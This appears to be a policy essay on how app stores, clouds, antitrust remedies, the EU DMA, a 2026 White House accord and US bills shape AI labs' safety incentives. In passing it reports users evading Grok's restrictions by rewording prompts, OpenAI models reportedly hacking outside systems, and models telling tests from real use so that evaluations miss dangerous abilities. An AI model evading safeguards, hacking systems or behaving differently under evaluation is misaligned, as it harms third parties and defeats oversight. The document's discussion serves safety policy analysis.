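In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to use this power against Grok and X, Elon Musk's social network. People were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and sharing them on X, and the senators wanted both apps removed until Musk dealt with the problem. In their letter, quoted in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden), they warned that ignoring Grok would undermine the companies' claim in court that their stores are safer than direct downloads. They added that, under government pressure, both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

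By January 9, X appeared to have limited image requests from non-paying users, but the tools still worked for subscribers and in the separate Grok app, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Apple said little in public but explained its actions in a January 30 letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, 9to5Mac reports. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found that both apps broke its rules, demanded a plan for better moderation, and rejected the first update as inadequate. Apple then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok.

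Apple's threat seems to have made xAI do more, though xAI was also under pressure from Indonesia and Malaysia, which had blocked Grok that month. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests. Apple also acted only after the images had spread. Its reviewers can check whether an app undresses people in photographs, but they would struggle to discover that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a virus.

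A distributor's threat to remove an app works best on a lab that depends on that distributor. Suppose a lab makes $500 million a year in profit through an app store, and leaving out a $50 million filter creates a 20% chance that the store removes its app for a year. The filter saves the lab $100 million on average, so the lab pays for it even if it protects only strangers. A lab that makes $100 million through the store would save only $20 million, so it wouldn't pay. A lab with a strong website gets better terms from Apple, but Apple has less influence over that lab's safety work.

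Apple, Google and Meta run competing assistants, so if one of them blocks a lab's product on safety grounds, the lab might reasonably want to appeal to someone outside that company.

### Clouds and business customers

A cloud provider can see which businesses use a model and how heavily, so it could notice some kinds of misuse that an app store would miss. Microsoft, for example, filters requests to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, and customers must apply for permission to weaken the filters. Such checks can add to the lab's own checks or replace them.

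However, a cloud provider loses money when it refuses a customer. In the earlier example of a $100 sale of Claude, Amazon kept about $33 in fees and profit on computing, twice what Anthropic had left after paying its bills. Amazon would then have at least as much financial reason as Anthropic to keep a questionable customer. It would be more careful if the law made it share responsibility for damage it could have prevented.

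Business buyers can demand security tests, promises about data and compensation when a model fails. These terms give a lab more incentive to prevent harm to the buyer, but not to other people. To protect the public, a government could require tests for biological misuse in its contracts. But large public contracts don't automatically favour caution. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, arose because the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions.

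### The remedies in the American search case

Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling in the government's search case against Google also covers AI assistants, because he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into that market. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. In December 2025 he limited Google's default placement deals to one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

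Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for placement, partly because companies such as Apple and Mozilla depend on the money. A ban might have saved Google billions of dollars that it now pays distributors, if most users had kept choosing its search engine. Under the ruling, Apple can take Google's money, also offer placement to a rival, and renegotiate the price every year. Rival labs get more chances to bid, but distributors probably gain the most.

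The one-year limit could increase racing, because a lab that wants to replace Google knows when the next contest will be. It could also discourage work that is useful to only one distributor. Suppose adapting its safeguards to one company's phones costs Google $20 million and is worth $15 million a year to it. A two-year contract would cover the cost. With a one-year contract, Google would lose $5 million unless the contract was renewed, so it might not do the work.

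The limits on placement deals don't obviously apply to Apple's use of Google's models in Siri, because Apple doesn't distribute the Gemini app as part of that arrangement.

### Whether Europe's gatekeeper law covers assistants

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the European law that made Apple allow other app stores on the iPhone. It applies to companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for particular services, including app stores, search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the law and economics research centre ICLE, explains how the DMA applies to AI.

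The DMA already covers AI features inside a designated service. The Commission has used it to open a proceeding on how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that its own services use, and how it must offer search data on fair terms to rivals, including chatbots with search functions. Equal access would move some of Google's advantage to rival labs and could make default placement on Android less valuable. It would also give more companies' agents access to sensitive parts of a phone. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device, but companies could dispute whether a restriction is really for safety.

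Standalone assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. ICLE reports that some scholars want the Commission to investigate whether to add AI services to the list, while others think the existing category of virtual assistants is broad enough. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests by providing access to other services or controlling devices, which describes ChatGPT with its plugins fairly well. In its first review of the DMA, the Commission decided that the law did not need amending, and it has concentrated on AI inside existing gatekeepers' services.

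If the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DMA, OpenAI could no longer forbid merchants to charge less on their own websites. A merchant that paid OpenAI a 4% fee could then offer shoppers a lower price elsewhere, which would limit the fee and leave more money with merchants and their customers. OpenAI would also have to rank rival services fairly against its own. The DMA would reduce what OpenAI could earn from controlling access to shoppers, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to test a model for dangerous abilities.

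### Fee caps, choice screens and portable data

A cap on app store commissions would let labs keep more of their subscription revenue, which could make some safety spending profitable. For example, the $80 million safety measure described earlier would lose the lab $10 million at a 30% commission but gain it $5 million at 15%. The cap wouldn't change the lab's decision about a measure that brought in no subscriptions.

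If assistants compete, a cap on what they charge merchants would instead move money from users to merchants. In the earlier example of competing assistants, merchants paid $6 a month for access to a user, and the user paid $5. If a regulator capped the merchants' payment at $3, the user's price would rise to $8 and the lab would still earn $3. Similarly, when Chicago capped the commissions that food delivery apps charged restaurants during the pandemic, DoorDash added a $1.50 "Chicago Fee" to customers' orders. Users of a free assistant would probably get a worse model or more advertising instead of a bill.

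Lower merchant fees could also reduce labs' incentive to rush, because each user or default placement would be worth less to them. But the fees might have to fall a lot. In the earlier example of two labs competing for a $10 billion placement, each would gain from cutting its tests short unless the placement's value fell below $2 billion.

A choice screen divides the market between labs according to what users pick. If two labs share a $10 billion market and face the same risk of disaster as in that example, a lab gains from cutting tests only if being faster wins it more than 60% of the market. A choice screen could therefore reduce racing if many people stick with an assistant they already know. It would also stop a phone maker from selling one exclusive default, leaving more money with the labs, though less if they had to pay to appear on the screen. In 2020 Google began auctioning places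 on its European choice screen for search engines, and it later made them free after rivals complained.

A data portability rule would let people take their saved memories and preferences to another assistant, so labs would have to offer better terms to keep their users. If this reduced the profit on each user from $3 to $1 a month, a lab with 100 million users would make $2.4 billion less a year, about twice the estimated yearly cost of Anthropic's safety computing. Careless labs would also lose users more easily, but labs would be more tempted to race each other and loosen their filters.

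### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by board members.

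The companies have since agreed on dates with the administration. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each must do the following by December 31:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

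These promises will raise safety spending a little at any company that isn't already doing what it promised. They are cheap for the richest labs. If an audit cost $20 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with about five hours of revenue at its average rate in the first half of 2026. The accord does little to change who earns the profits, and Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, which all distribute other companies' models, did not sign it.

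It is less clear that the accord will make labs act on what their safety teams and auditors find. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might be harder to ignore, but New York's vehicle testers showed that inspectors can be lenient when the people they inspect choose them.

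The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". A lab that expected poor compliance to lead to a strict law would have a financial reason to keep its promises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

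| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
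| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

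None of the three would override stronger state laws, although earlier federal proposals would have. A June draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act in July aimed for uniform national standards and scaled its requirements to the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Passage is far from certain, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

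State laws therefore matter, but their penalties can be small. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly $1 million every 16 minutes. Under the European Union's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from that half-year alone would be about $490 million, close to the estimated cost of its safety computing in the same period.

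### What binding standards would change

A law that made every lab finish its tests would end the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and no lab would have to trust the others. It would work less well if a foreign competitor could ignore the law and still sell to the same customers.

A safety standard can also change the split between labs and distributors. If a phone maker's second-best model failed a government test, the lab that supplies its best model could charge more. In the earlier bargaining example, the lab's income rose from 35 to 55 when the value of the phone maker's alternative fell from 60 to 20. A strict standard could therefore make the labs that pass it richer while raising costs for everyone in the market. Paying for the same tests would be hard on small developers, which is a good reason to scale some requirements to a developer's size, though a dangerous model needs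 thorough tests even if its developer is small.

A minimum standard raises spending only if it requires more than labs already do. The companies will write their own standards under the White House accord, so those may differ little from current practice. Tests could also miss dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of this because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators who work inside a company could also study how a model behaves in everyday use, though they might become too friendly with the people they are checking.

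### Liability and subsidies

Liability makes a lab pay for harm that it could otherwise ignore. Suppose a lab's agents cause $200 million of damage a year to strangers' computers, and a $60 million monitoring system would halve it. The system is a pure cost to the lab unless it must compensate the victims, in which case it buys the system to save $100 million in compensation. The lab can recover some of what it still pays victims by charging customers more.

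As Shavell's argument implies, liability works best for harms the lab can afford to compensate. Victims must also be able to trace the harm to a particular model. Requiring labs to carry insurance would help somewhat with larger harms, since insurers could charge careless labs more, but there are also limits to what insurers can pay.

A subsidy avoids taking money from labs. Suppose a government paid a quarter of the cost of safety computing, and Anthropic responded by raising its spending from $580 million to $638 million every six months. The government would pay about $160 million for $58 million of extra research, because most of the subsidy would go to work Anthropic was already doing. Grants to universities and small developers would probably add more research per dollar, since these groups have less money of their own.

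Tsoy finds that minimum standards, audits, fines and subsidies generally maintain or raise safety investment, but that strict requirements reduce profits and could drive a lab out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes.

### When labs agree to slow down together

Competition law makes it risky for labs to agree among themselves to slow the race. Courts tend to treat agreements between competitors to delay products or limit output as harmful to customers, and American buyers can sue for three times their losses. If customers proved that a joint three-month delay had cost them $1 billion, the labs could owe them $3 billion.

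A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. An American engineers' society once banned its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Encouragement from officials doesn't necessarily protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that tacit government approval would not have given oil companies immunity for fixing prices. The White House accord therefore offers weak protection to labs that want to agree on release dates.

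Labs have more freedom to share information about attacks, study a safety problem together or develop common tests than to agree on a joint slowdown. American law treats registered joint research more leniently, and these activities don't require anyone to hold back a product. A law like the SAFE AI Act would avoid much of the difficulty with joint slowdowns, because the government would set the limit and each lab would only have to obey it.

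Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between labs. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhaust. The companies had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to use it fully. Labs could similarly agree on a common safety standard and then discourage each other from exceeding it. A joint slowdown would also protect the leading labs' income, which would allow them to spend more on safety but not require them to.

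### Leaving markets alone, or setting a safety floor

The case for waiting to regulate distribution is fairly strong. ICLE doubts that the older companies will control AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though Google and others had far more data and users. It is equally uncertain that today's assistants will become lasting gatekeepers, and a regulator that guesses wrong could discourage useful experiments. Rinehart similarly argues that giving users a right to send shopping agents to any site would override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before anyone had settled on standards. But he also quotes the economist John Horton, who sees this early period as a chance to write better rules before bad habits become fixed.

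Regulators can usually correct a mistake about merchant fees. If an assistant overcharges shops for two years, a regulator can cap the fee in the third, although some shops may have closed by then. Nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed. Because waiting is much more dangerous when the potential harm is severe, it makes sense to wait longer for evidence before making distribution rules than before making safety rules.

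Supporters of a safety floor, a legal minimum that every lab must meet, argue that no change in distribution can replace it, because a lower commission gives a lab no financial reason to prevent harm that falls only on outsiders. This is largely right, but other measures can also protect outsiders. Apple's threat helped the people in Grok's images, and liability can help too. However, Apple acted after the harm was visible, and liability depends on the lab being able to pay, while a floor can require precautions before anything goes wrong.

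A floor also has to keep up with the models it covers. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. The labs would probably have replaced their current models several times by then.
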